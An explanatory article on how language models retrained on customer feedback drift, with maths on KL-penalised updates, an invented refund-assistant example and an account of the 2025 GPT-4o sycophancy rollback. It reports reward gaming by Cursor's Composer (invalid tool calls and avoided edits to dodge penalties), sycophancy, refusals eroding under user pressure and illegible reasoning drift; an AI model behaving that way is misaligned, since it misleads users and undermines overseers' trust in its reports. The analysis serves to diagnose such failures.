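# Drift in AI models that learn from customer interactions, and how interpretability can reveal it

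## How does a deployed model learn from its customers, and what counts as drift?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most companies freeze the weights before they release a model, so conversations with customers don't change them. But some companies use those conversations, which show what worked and what failed, to train successive versions of the model.

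Drift is gradual change in a model that learns from its customers, either in the data that train it or in how it behaves. Each update may be small enough to pass inspection, but over several months the updates can add up to a change that nobody at the company would have approved. Engineers can look for drift in the model's answers or in its internal workings, which the field of interpretability studies.

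We will use an invented example throughout. An online retailer runs a customer-support assistant and updates it every week using customers' ratings. In some conversations, which we call disputed cases, the customer presses for a refund that the retailer's policy does not allow. At the start, the assistant agrees to the refund in 2% of disputed cases.

### One update cycle

On Monday the retailer releases a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. That checkpoint answers customers all week, and the retailer's software logs each conversation along with anything the customer did that might be informative, such as giving a thumbs-up, complaining, or sending a second message about the same problem. A feedback signal is any such action that the retailer turns into training information.

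At the weekend, engineers remove names and card numbers, throw out the spam, and convert the signals into training data. Often they convert them into a reward, a number that training is meant to increase, but they can also produce a set of good answers for the model to imitate. The training run adjusts the weights and produces a candidate checkpoint, which the engineers check with a fixed set of tests. If it passes, they release it on Monday and the cycle starts again.

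From then on, the conversations come from the new checkpoint. The main difference from ordinary training on a fixed dataset is that the assistant's answers affect what customers write back, which is then used to train the assistant.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, already runs this cycle and can complete a round in about five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. A close counterpart in customer support is Fin, an AI support agent from the software company Intercom. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* announced in 2026 that nearly all of the agent's English chat and email conversations had moved from the big laboratories' general models to Apex 1.0, a model the company had trained for customer service. According to VentureBeat, that training included reinforcement learning (explained below) based on real resolution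 outcomes. Fin has since released Apex 2.0, which combines a stronger base model with new training data.

Not everyone who uses such a product helps to train it. Fin does not train on data from businesses that opt out, which can still use the service, or from those whose workspaces it hosts in the EU or Australia. So the people whose behaviour shapes a model can be an unrepresentative sample of the people it answers.

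### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the customer knowingly gives, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down or a "yes" when the assistant asks whether the problem is solved. It is easy to count but provides very little information. If the assistant correctly refuses to give a customer money, a thumbs-down could mean that the explanation was bad, or only that the customer wanted the money.

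Implicit feedback is what a company infers from customers' behaviour. Cursor tracks whether the code its agent wrote stays in the customer's files, and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up. Support companies have no equivalent of code that stays in a file, so they rely on whether customers reply and what they write.

Silence is the weakest of these signals. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes a "hard" resolution, which usually requires the customer to confirm that the issue is resolved, from a "soft" one, which the system records when the customer leaves without asking for more help. But customers also leave for other reasons. In *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), a post on Intercom's user forum, a business customer complains that many of its assumed resolutions had not resolved the issue. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*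 (2026), another post there, adds that even a customer who confirms a fix may later find that it did not work. These are two users' complaints, not measurements, but the problem they describe is easy to believe. The second user asks Intercom to count customers who start a new conversation within a set time, which would be a better signal than silence, but a slower one.

Written follow-ups carry more information than simpler signals, but they are also more ambiguous. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting a model to individual users, states the assumption behind most of this work: each user has a level of satisfaction with a response that nobody can observe, and after the user gives feedback, the next response should on average satisfy them more than the last one did. The paper lists ways this can fail in a given conversation: the model may misread the feedback, the follow-up may simply move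 the task along, or the user's goals may change. For the retailer, a satisfying response may also be the wrong one, since a customer who talks the assistant into an improper refund will probably be very satisfied.

A single message can also contain several lessons. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts and sorts them by their relation to the original request. A "Fix" is something that every valid answer needed, a "Spec" is an optional refinement that suits this occasion, and a "Null" offers nothing reliable to learn. Suppose a customer writes, "You have the wrong order date, a numbered list would be easier to follow, and please change my address." The date is a Fix, the numbered list is a Spec, and the change of address is a Null because it is a new request. Giving the whole message one negative score would lose these distinctions,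 and training on the whole message might lead the model to send numbered lists to everyone.

### How feedback changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The training program shows the model a prompt and a good answer, then adjusts the weights to make each successive token of that answer more probable. The retailer could collect replies that earned a thumbs-up and train the assistant to produce more like them.

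In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each whole reply a reward, and the program makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The reward often comes from a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that this is a separate model that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Companies also combine several rewards. OpenAI says it does supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning with rewards from a variety of sources (quoted in Willison, 2025). In one 2025 update, it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as another reward.

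Left to itself, this process would push a model towards anything that scores well, however strange. Developers therefore usually make it pay for moving away from a reference model, typically the version from which training began. Training then tries to raise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. To compute it, we divide the new model's probability for an answer it wrote by the reference model's probability for the same answer, take the logarithm, and average over many such answers. The result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence, so a larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

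Lambert derives the model that balances the two terms best. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the support assistant's reference model concedes in 2% of disputed cases, and conceding always earns 0.1 more reward than refusing. The best-balanced model then concedes in 2.2% of those cases with β at 1, and in about 3.3% with β at 0.2. So the penalty limits how far one update moves the model, but it doesn't correct a reward that favors the wrong behavior.

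Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It learns from preference pairs, each of which consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For each response, the program takes the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model. Training then lowers this number:

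−log σ(β × [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected])

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The total falls when the new model favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model did, and the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly cause the largest adjustments. Lambert points out that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, with that of the rejected response falling further. Some researchers suspect that this raises the probability of behaviour that appears in none of the pairs, but the practical effect is not well understood.

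A live support chat produces only one reply to each message, so the retailer would have to construct its pairs. It could generate a second reply afterwards and ask a person or another model to choose between the two.

A model can also learn from users without ratings or pairs. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train directly on follow-up messages, which they say companies typically discard. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES but adds a sentence, and the user objects. The method shows the model the objection along with the original question and recomputes the probability of each token in the old answer. Training then discourages the tokens that became less probable, which in this example are the extra words.

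The researchers trained four small open models on 14,000 real conversations, and scores mostly rose. One model, Qwen3-4B, went from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers its answers, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard math and coding prompts. The drop was unintended and came with the same update as the gain, so a team that looked only at AlpacaEval would have missed it.

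### Changes that leave the weights alone

An assistant can appear to learn without any change to its weights. It can save a note that a customer prefers email and read it next time, or retrieve a help-centre article that someone corrected yesterday. An engineer can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation. Gradient Flow's 2026 newsletter *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts memories, revised instructions and weight updates as forms of continual learning, since each can carry a lesson from one conversation to the next.

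Some of these ways of learning are much easier for a company to undo than others. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This is a little too bleak for a company that keeps its old checkpoints. It can restore last month's model, though it would lose everything useful the model had learned since.

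General-purpose assistants have mostly combined memory features with occasional new versions. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, December 2025) reported that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. According to Willison, GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, received five major updates between its launch and May 2025. Fin's support models also come in numbered releases.

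Some narrower products, where feedback is quick and plentiful, have updated their models' weights almost continuously. The clearest example is Cursor's Tab, which suggests code while a programmer types. Cursor reported that it needed no more than two hours to release a new checkpoint and gather enough user data for another round of training. Gradient Flow expects routine weight updates to spread first in high-volume work with clear feedback, and names customer-facing work as one of the clearest early markets for continual learning in general. The retailer's weekly updates are more frequent than the usual releases of a general assistant but far less frequent than Cursor's.

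"Near-continuous" here means that updates are frequent. Cursor's engineers still produce separate checkpoints, and they test each new version of Composer, their coding agent, before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative worries about a more continuous form of learning, in which a model's weights change while it is serving users. Evaluators would then have no fixed version to test, and the model would have changed by the time they reported their results.

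### Three kinds of drift

**Training-data drift** is a change over time in the interactions and feedback used to train successive updates of a model. After Christmas, for instance, more of the retailer's logged interactions are about returns.

**Concept drift** is a change in what the right answer is. If the retailer extends its return window from 30 days to 60, an assistant that still refuses returns on day 45 is now wrong, even though the assistant itself has not changed.

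**Behavioural drift** is a change in how different versions of a model respond to the same inputs. To measure it, the retailer could keep 1,000 old disputes and test every checkpoint on them. If the first checkpoint concedes in 20 of them and the one released twelve weeks later concedes in 50, the model's behaviour has drifted.

Mixing these up leads to the wrong repair. Suppose disputes grow from 5% of conversations to 15%, while the assistant still concedes in 2% of disputes, as it always has. Improper refunds rise from 10 to 30 per 10,000 conversations, and the finance department sees them triple. Retraining the assistant to fix a sudden fault would waste time, because its behavior in disputes hasn't changed.

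The three can cause one another. A January full of angry customers may change how the next checkpoint behaves, and so may old ratings that reflect last year's policy. But behaviour can also drift while the data hold steady. If the feedback slightly favours concessions every week, and each weekly update follows it, the assistant can keep becoming more willing to concede.

Concept drift also complicates the measurement. Once the return window is longer, some of the 1,000 archived disputes have a new correct answer, and the retailer has to relabel them. Behavioural drift is therefore defined by the model's responses rather than its errors, because the error rate can change when the rules change, even if the model's responses don't.

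### Hard cases

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same checkpoint may refuse a refund request and an hour later grant one with identical wording. Drift requires a change in the underlying probabilities, so this variation does not count. However, those probabilities can be observed only through samples. An assistant with a true concession rate of 2% will usually concede between 11 and 29 times in a single pass through 1,000 disputes, so a count of 26 does not show that the rate has changed.

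Over a long conversation, a retailer's assistant can go from being firm and polite to agreeing with everything the customer says. People often call this drift too, and it may matter a good deal to the retailer, but the model's weights are the same at message forty as at message one. Its behaviour changes because its input now includes forty messages of pressure. If a later checkpoint gives in sooner on the same transcript, that is behavioural drift. This could well happen if conversations like this one earn good ratings and go into the training data.

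Changes to the system prompt can also alter a deployed model's behavior. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. One cause was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16 to make the model less wordy. The Decoder reports that the instruction capped final responses at 100 words unless the task required more detail, and that a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop in quality. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The other causes were also changes to the product around the model, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) confirms that the weights were unaffected.

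The system prompt is part of the input, so this was not behavioural drift under the definition used here, though it must have felt exactly like drift to users. Anthropic found the early reports hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problem at first. A company in this position needs to keep a dated record of every prompt change and compare checkpoints under one fixed prompt. Otherwise it may search the weights for a fault that is in the prompt. However, the prompt's effects can end up in the weights if the company trains its next checkpoint on feedback collected under the bad prompt.

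Behavioural drift, as defined here, includes changes that everybody wanted. One new version of Cursor's Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the new version makes no suggestion in situations where the old one did, that is drift, even though it is also an improvement. The definition leaves out intent because a test can detect that a model changed but not what its developers intended. To separate planned changes from unplanned ones, the retailer has to write down the purpose of each update beforehand. If the plan was shorter replies, and the new checkpoint writes shorter replies but also concedes in 3% of disputes, the retailer can see from the record that the concessions were unplanned.

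### Why look inside the model

Between its input and its output, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some directions in those activations, called features, correspond at least roughly to concepts people can name. Researchers can read features with tools such as sparse autoencoders and probes. If the assistant has a feature for placating an angry customer, that feature might grow stronger from one checkpoint to the next while the number of concessions stays within the range expected by chance.

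The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking, after every batch of updates, whether the features that make a model refuse harmful requests are still there. It also conceded in January 2026 that mature methods for tracking such structures through training did not yet exist.

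## Why does learning from customers shift behaviour that nobody meant to change?

Customers' ratings reward some behaviour that the company doesn't want to teach. A thumbs-up on a support chat may reflect a clear explanation, a friendly tone or a refund that the policy didn't allow, and the company reduces all of this to a single number. Training then makes the model more likely to do anything that tends to come with a high number.

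### The effect of one update

The model that best balances reward against the KL penalty, as described earlier, gives each answer to a prompt this probability:

reference probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

The exponential tilt of a reference model gives each answer a probability equal to its reference probability × exp(reward/β), divided by Z, the sum of that product over all possible answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof that this tilted model has the highest average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For any model, that score equals β log Z minus β times the model's KL divergence from the tilted model. Z is the same for every model, and the divergence is zero only for the tilted model itself, so no other model scores as high.

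In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) treat the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. They show that without the KL penalty, training collapses the model into a degenerate distribution with almost none of its original variety.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, split the reward into concepts:

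log new probability = log reference probability + (1/β) × (score for concept 1 + score for concept 2 + …) + a constant

For the support assistant, the concepts might include solving the problem, staying polite and giving the customer money. Each adds its own term, whether or not anybody meant to reward it. This split assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, which is doubtful here because an assistant that concedes a refund usually apologises too. Even without that assumption, training makes answers with a given property more likely if the property merely accompanies approval, just as it does for properties that somebody wanted.

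*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out exactly when a behaviour becomes more common. The tilt increases a yes-or-no behaviour such as conceding if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the reference model's concessions than among its refusals. When the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but when it is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the result.

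### How small updates add up

Suppose wrongly conceding a refund earns 0.1β more reward than refusing. The tilt multiplies the odds of conceding (the probability of conceding divided by the probability of refusing) by e^0.1, or about 1.105. One update raises the rate of wrong concessions from 2% to 2.2%, a change far too small to detect in the retailer's 1,000 archived disputes.

What happens after that depends on the reference model. If the retailer always penalises departures from the original model, every update has the same target and the rate stays near 2.2%. If it penalises departures from last week's checkpoint, the odds grow by the same factor every week.

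| Updates | Anchored to the original model | Anchored to the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 5% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 13% |
| 30 | 2.2% | 29% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 75% |

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, derive the general rule by substituting each update's formula into the next. After k updates, each anchored to the previous version, the best model is the same as it would be after one update from the original with a penalty of β/k. The retailer's engineers would see the same β in their settings every week, but by week 50 the assistant would have moved as far from the original as a single update with a penalty of β/50 would have taken it.

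The calculation assumes that the advantage of conceding stays constant and that every update reaches the optimum. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which describes the same "accumulated tilting" in image generators and links it to reward hacking, makes equivalent assumptions. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, which would slow the growth. Still, the rule held up fairly well when Ackermann and colleagues trained one model with β at 0.3 and a moving reference, and another with β at 0.06 and a fixed one. The two should have earned the same reward after five resets, and they roughly did. However, a separate "gold" reward model, standing in for true quality, scored the model with the moving reference significantly higher, which the formula does not explain.

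Behaviour that starts out very rare can also grow this way. If the assistant at first wrongly conceded in only one dispute in 10,000, the same advantage would take about 53 weekly updates to raise that rate to 2%, so the retailer could test for a year and see very little of the behaviour.

Compounding can reverse the direction of drift. Suppose β is 2 and refusals always earn a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten wrongful concessions earn nothing, because the customer still complains about the delay, but the tenth delights the customer and earns 2. Concessions earn less than refusals on average, and the first update lowers the concession rate from 2% to 1.8%. An engineer who checked only that update would conclude that the feedback was making the assistant stricter. But with a moving reference, the rate returns to 2% after the second update, then rises to 2.7% after the third and 16% after the sixth.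 The delighted customers matter more with each update, which is the effect of extreme rewards that Shapira and colleagues describe.

Engineers have good reasons to use a moving reference, even though it lets drift compound. A fixed reference holds back good changes as well as bad ones. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that a penalty tied to the original model has to be weak if the model is to improve much. They prove that under a weak penalty, a basic form of reinforcement learning can drive the probability of the best answers close to zero even while the average reward rises, and progress then stalls for a very long time. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty at every step and large progress overall. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on summarising Reddit posts, resets raised a small model's win rate against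 reference summaries from 62% to 78%, and helped three of the four models they tried.

Fresh feedback could help correct drift where the reward model is wrong about what people want. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that when researchers retrained the reward model on new judgements each round, models exploited its errors less and less, although most ways of starting each round often failed to undo early damage. Such feedback doesn't help the retailer much, because customers in disputes do want the refund, and a more accurate model of their preferences would still reward conceding.

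### Who gives feedback, and when

Most customers never rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of developers using a coding assistant called Cider Chat, found thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of turns. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public tool for reviewing research papers. Its users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw. The few who respond may differ from the rest, and the direction of the bias varies. Votes on the reviewing tool were mostly positive, 407 to 283, but in the chat logs labelled for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), users often wrote negative feedback in later turns and seldom wrote positive feedback.

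Suppose that 60% of customers are happy with a correct refusal and 95% with a wrongful refund. Suppose also that unhappy customers are ten times as likely to leave a rating, the most extreme ratio in the main simulation of *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026). Then 13% of the ratings on refusals are positive, against 66% of those on wrongful refunds. The true gap of 35 percentage points grows to about 52 in the ratings, so a reward based on them exaggerates the advantage of giving wrongful refunds. If the retailer later moves the rating button or starts asking for ratings by email, the mix of respondents changes and the training data drift with it.

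Customers also rate a conversation before finding out whether the advice was any good, and nobody asks the people who pay for the refunds to rate it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude in conversations that could disempower the user, for instance by distorting the user's picture of reality. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Where the harm seemed to have actually happened, approval was well below average when the distortion affected users' value judgements or actions, but above average when it affected their beliefs. This may be because people with a false belief don't know that it is false.

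Some approval may come from users who got something they shouldn't have. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that the messages leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than a random sample. The difference was small and the study doesn't establish why it exists, but a company that trained only on conversations that received positive feedback would give toxic messages extra weight.

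Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to the same source. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer agreement, the reward model learns to give agreement higher scores, and optimisation amplifies this bias. These reward gaps were common in their experiments and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried. The best-known example in a product is OpenAI's overly agreeable GPT-4o update of 2025.

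### What never reaches the training data

A rule for discarding training data can act as a reward. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained invalid tool calls. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This let it avoid the negative reward for failing, because discarded examples earned nothing. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

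Another gap in Cursor's reward was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, so Composer couldn't be penalised for code it never wrote. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing would have fallen sharply if the engineers hadn't noticed and changed the reward. The retailer could easily make the same mistake. If it excludes every conversation that the assistant hands to a human agent, which seems reasonable because the human did the work, the assistant may learn to hand over anything difficult.

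Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also exposes such tricks, because a trick that passes a benchmark is less likely to satisfy real users who want their work done. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. This is fair for code, where the user and the company mostly want the same thing, but in a refund dispute they want different things.

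Some behaviour can shift because it receives no score. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that when only the final answer earns a reward and there is no KL penalty, nothing limits how far a model's written reasoning can depart from ordinary language. Supervised fine-tuning does limit this drift, because the model has to keep matching a fixed set of examples. In their experiments, the drift appeared mainly on new tasks that the starting model couldn't already do. The retailer's assistant might write notes for the warehouse that no customer ever sees or rates, and those notes could become hard to read without reducing the assistant's reward.

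The data also lack examples of whatever the model has stopped doing. Each round of training uses conversations that the latest checkpoint produced, so later data come from a model that *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) describes as "sharper" than the first. At a 2% concession rate, the retailer's logs contain 49 refusals for every concession. At 75%, they contain one refusal for every three concessions, which leaves far fewer good refusals to learn from.

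This can happen without any reward model. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes the assistant each week to imitate the replies that earned a thumbs-up. With the satisfaction rates above, a concession is 95/60, or 1.58, times as likely to enter the training set as a refusal. If the assistant imitates that set perfectly, the odds of conceding grow by this factor every week, and the rate reaches 17% after five weeks and 67% after ten. Sullivan and Koller's limit does not prevent this, because it applies to one fixed set of examples and the retailer replaces its examples every week.

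### Forgetting

Neural networks tend to overwrite old abilities as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so updates that teach a coding assistant about new libraries could also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The Initiative also describes how refusals could erode when users object to them. Users who say "I'm a security professional, I need this for penetration testing" are usually telling the truth, and a model that learns from satisfied users then learns to give in to such objections. The feedback is teaching the model to comply, so this isn't forgetting. Forgetting can happen without such teaching, and it could weaken refusals on subjects that customers never raise. Searching the feedback for bad lessons would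 therefore find only the first problem.

The KL penalty gives little protection against forgetting. Training normally computes it on the training prompts, so if hardly any customers ask the retailer's assistant for something dangerous, the penalty does little to prevent changes in how it responds to such requests. If the reference model is last week's checkpoint, the penalty also preserves any forgetting that had already happened by then.

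The Initiative offers an argument rather than an experiment, but there is some evidence of losses like these. Bhalla and colleagues trained a model on Dolci, a widely used open set of preference pairs, and it became worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They attribute this to what the pairs taught, so it may be another case of learning the wrong lesson. Ackermann and colleagues found that a model lost some of its early gains on the task it was being trained to do. They trained it on maths problems, without any penalty, using a rule that checked the answers correctly throughout. On the problem types where it had started with 60–80% accuracy, its score rose from 68.0% to 76.2% in the first 250 steps and then slipped to 73.9% by step 1,000, while it kept improving on the easiest types.

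Sullivan and Koller describe measuring forgetting as the average KL divergence between the original model and the current one over a set of prompts. This picks up changes that no test was designed to detect, but it also counts improvements as forgetting.

### When a model changes its own data

Customers also adapt to the assistant. If they learn that it gives in when someone threatens to dispute the card payment, more of them will make the threat. The way the assistant handled earlier conversations therefore changes the ones it has later.

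Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of models that influence the data they learn from. One of their examples is a bank that charges risky-looking borrowers more interest and so makes them likelier to default. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. Repeated retraining reaches such a point when

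sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature < 1

Whether retraining settles depends on sensitivity times smoothness, divided by curvature. Sensitivity is the most that the data can move for a given change in the model. Smoothness is a limit on how abruptly the slope of the training loss can change, and curvature is the minimum steepness with which the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. When the ratio is below one, each retraining brings the model closer to the stable point. At one or above, retraining may never settle. In one simple failure, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts at least one half and 1 when it predicts less, so retraining flips the prediction between 1 and 0 forever.

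In a small case based on their biased-coin example, the loop does settle. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening when the forecast is 50%, and every extra point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. Retraining moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and it settles at 75%. But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 83%, even though the event would then happen only 77% of the time, because an exaggerated forecast makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the stable model must lie close to the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that without those conditions it can be arbitrarily worse. A company therefore can't infer that its model is good because it has stopped changing.

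None of these guarantees applies directly to a language model. A large network's training loss doesn't have the required curvature, and the theory assumes that releasing the same model twice would produce the same data, which is false if customers remember. But sensitivity does seem to play the same role, as the refund example illustrates. Suppose every update is anchored to the original model, and the advantage of conceding grows as customers learn that pressing works. If that advantage is 0.1β plus 10β times last week's concession rate, the rate settles at 2.9%. If 10β becomes 20β, the rate is 3.3% after one update, 6.6% after five, 13% after eight and 75% after ten. So even anchoring to a fixed model can fail if customers respond strongly enough, and in the early weeks a rate that will run away looks much like one that will settle.

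The forecaster who exaggerates also shows how a model can do better by changing its data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learning systems exploit this. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, either in who its users are or in what those users want. In the paper's simplest tests, ordinary training, which judges each prediction separately, almost never exploited such shifts. That changed when the researchers added an outer loop that trained many copies of the model and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had made their own future data easier now had an advantage, so they were more likely to be kept and copied.

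They then simulated a news recommender with 20 such copies. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests drifted further and the user base changed faster, usually leaving only one type of user after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, so the result shows only that the outer loop can strengthen them. The retailer would be running a similar outer loop if it tried several checkpoints for a month each and kept the one with the best ratings. A checkpoint could get the best ratings by driving away the customers who were hardest to please.

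In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) study when a feedback loop makes a user's interest in an item degenerate, meaning that it drifts without limit from where it began. In their model, interest rises when the user clicks on the item and falls when the user ignores it. Interest drifts away and never returns if each step has a maximum size and, once interest is far enough from the middle, the average step moves it further out. In their simulation, accurate recommenders sped up the drift because they kept showing users the items they already liked most. Random recommendations slowed it but didn't prevent it. Their main remedy was a constant supply of new items, so that no user saw any one item too many times.

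Unlike a news feed, a support assistant has little chance to reshape what any one customer wants, because most customers contact a retailer only a few times a year. The changes to worry about are in who gets in touch and what they have heard works.

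## What drift has been seen in products people use?

The usual early example is Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from conversations with people on Twitter. Within a day of its release in March 2016, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts did not come from learning, since Tay would repeat a sentence when asked to. In the better-documented cases since 2025, the problems came from training that the company had chosen to do, not from an attack.

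### GPT-4o and flattery

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that ChatGPT told a user that a joke proposal for a café serving soggy cereal "has potential".

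The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One of these was the extra reward computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said in an early assessment that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

This can happen even when the primary reward works as intended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3 and the thumbs reward raises it by 0.5. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.22. If it has 50%, flattery raises the combined score by 0.10, and training starts to make the model more flattering.

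The new version did well on most of OpenAI's checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Engineers had made many versions with slightly different training recipes, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one, known internally as HH, stood out in these tests. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back every day.

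The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in them, among other things, and those ratings had just helped to train the model. A version that has learned to earn approval will tend to get it, whatever else has changed. The retailer would have the same problem. With the satisfaction rates used earlier (60% for a correct refusal and 95% for a wrongful refund), a checkpoint that wrongly grants refunds in 13% of disputes instead of 2% would raise satisfaction in disputes from 61% to 65%, so the extra wrongful refunds would make it win the A/B test.

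OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found it too eager to validate the user and to keep the conversation going, and three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some expert testers sensed a problem, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. The two accounts may differ mostly in the name they give to the same complaint.

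OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's managers therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's impressions, and they decided based on the metrics.

Users complained as soon as they got the update. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

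Staff then reviewed what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. That focus probably contributed, but it is unclear how much of the change the thumbs reward caused, because neither OpenAI nor the newspaper describes retraining the model without it to see whether the flattery went away. OpenAI also saw cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

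The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. In March, he and other leaders had already received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

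Slower drift makes this problem worse. If the retailer's concession rate has risen from 2% to 13% over 20 weekly updates, restoring last week's checkpoint lowers it only to 12%. To get back to 2%, the retailer would have to give up five months of improvements.

OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the A/B results look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effects to be small.

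OpenAI's plan for the reward itself is less convincing. OpenAI said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, but HH also did well on whether users came back the next day, which is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. A better measure would have to capture whether the advice helped the user, which is much harder to observe.

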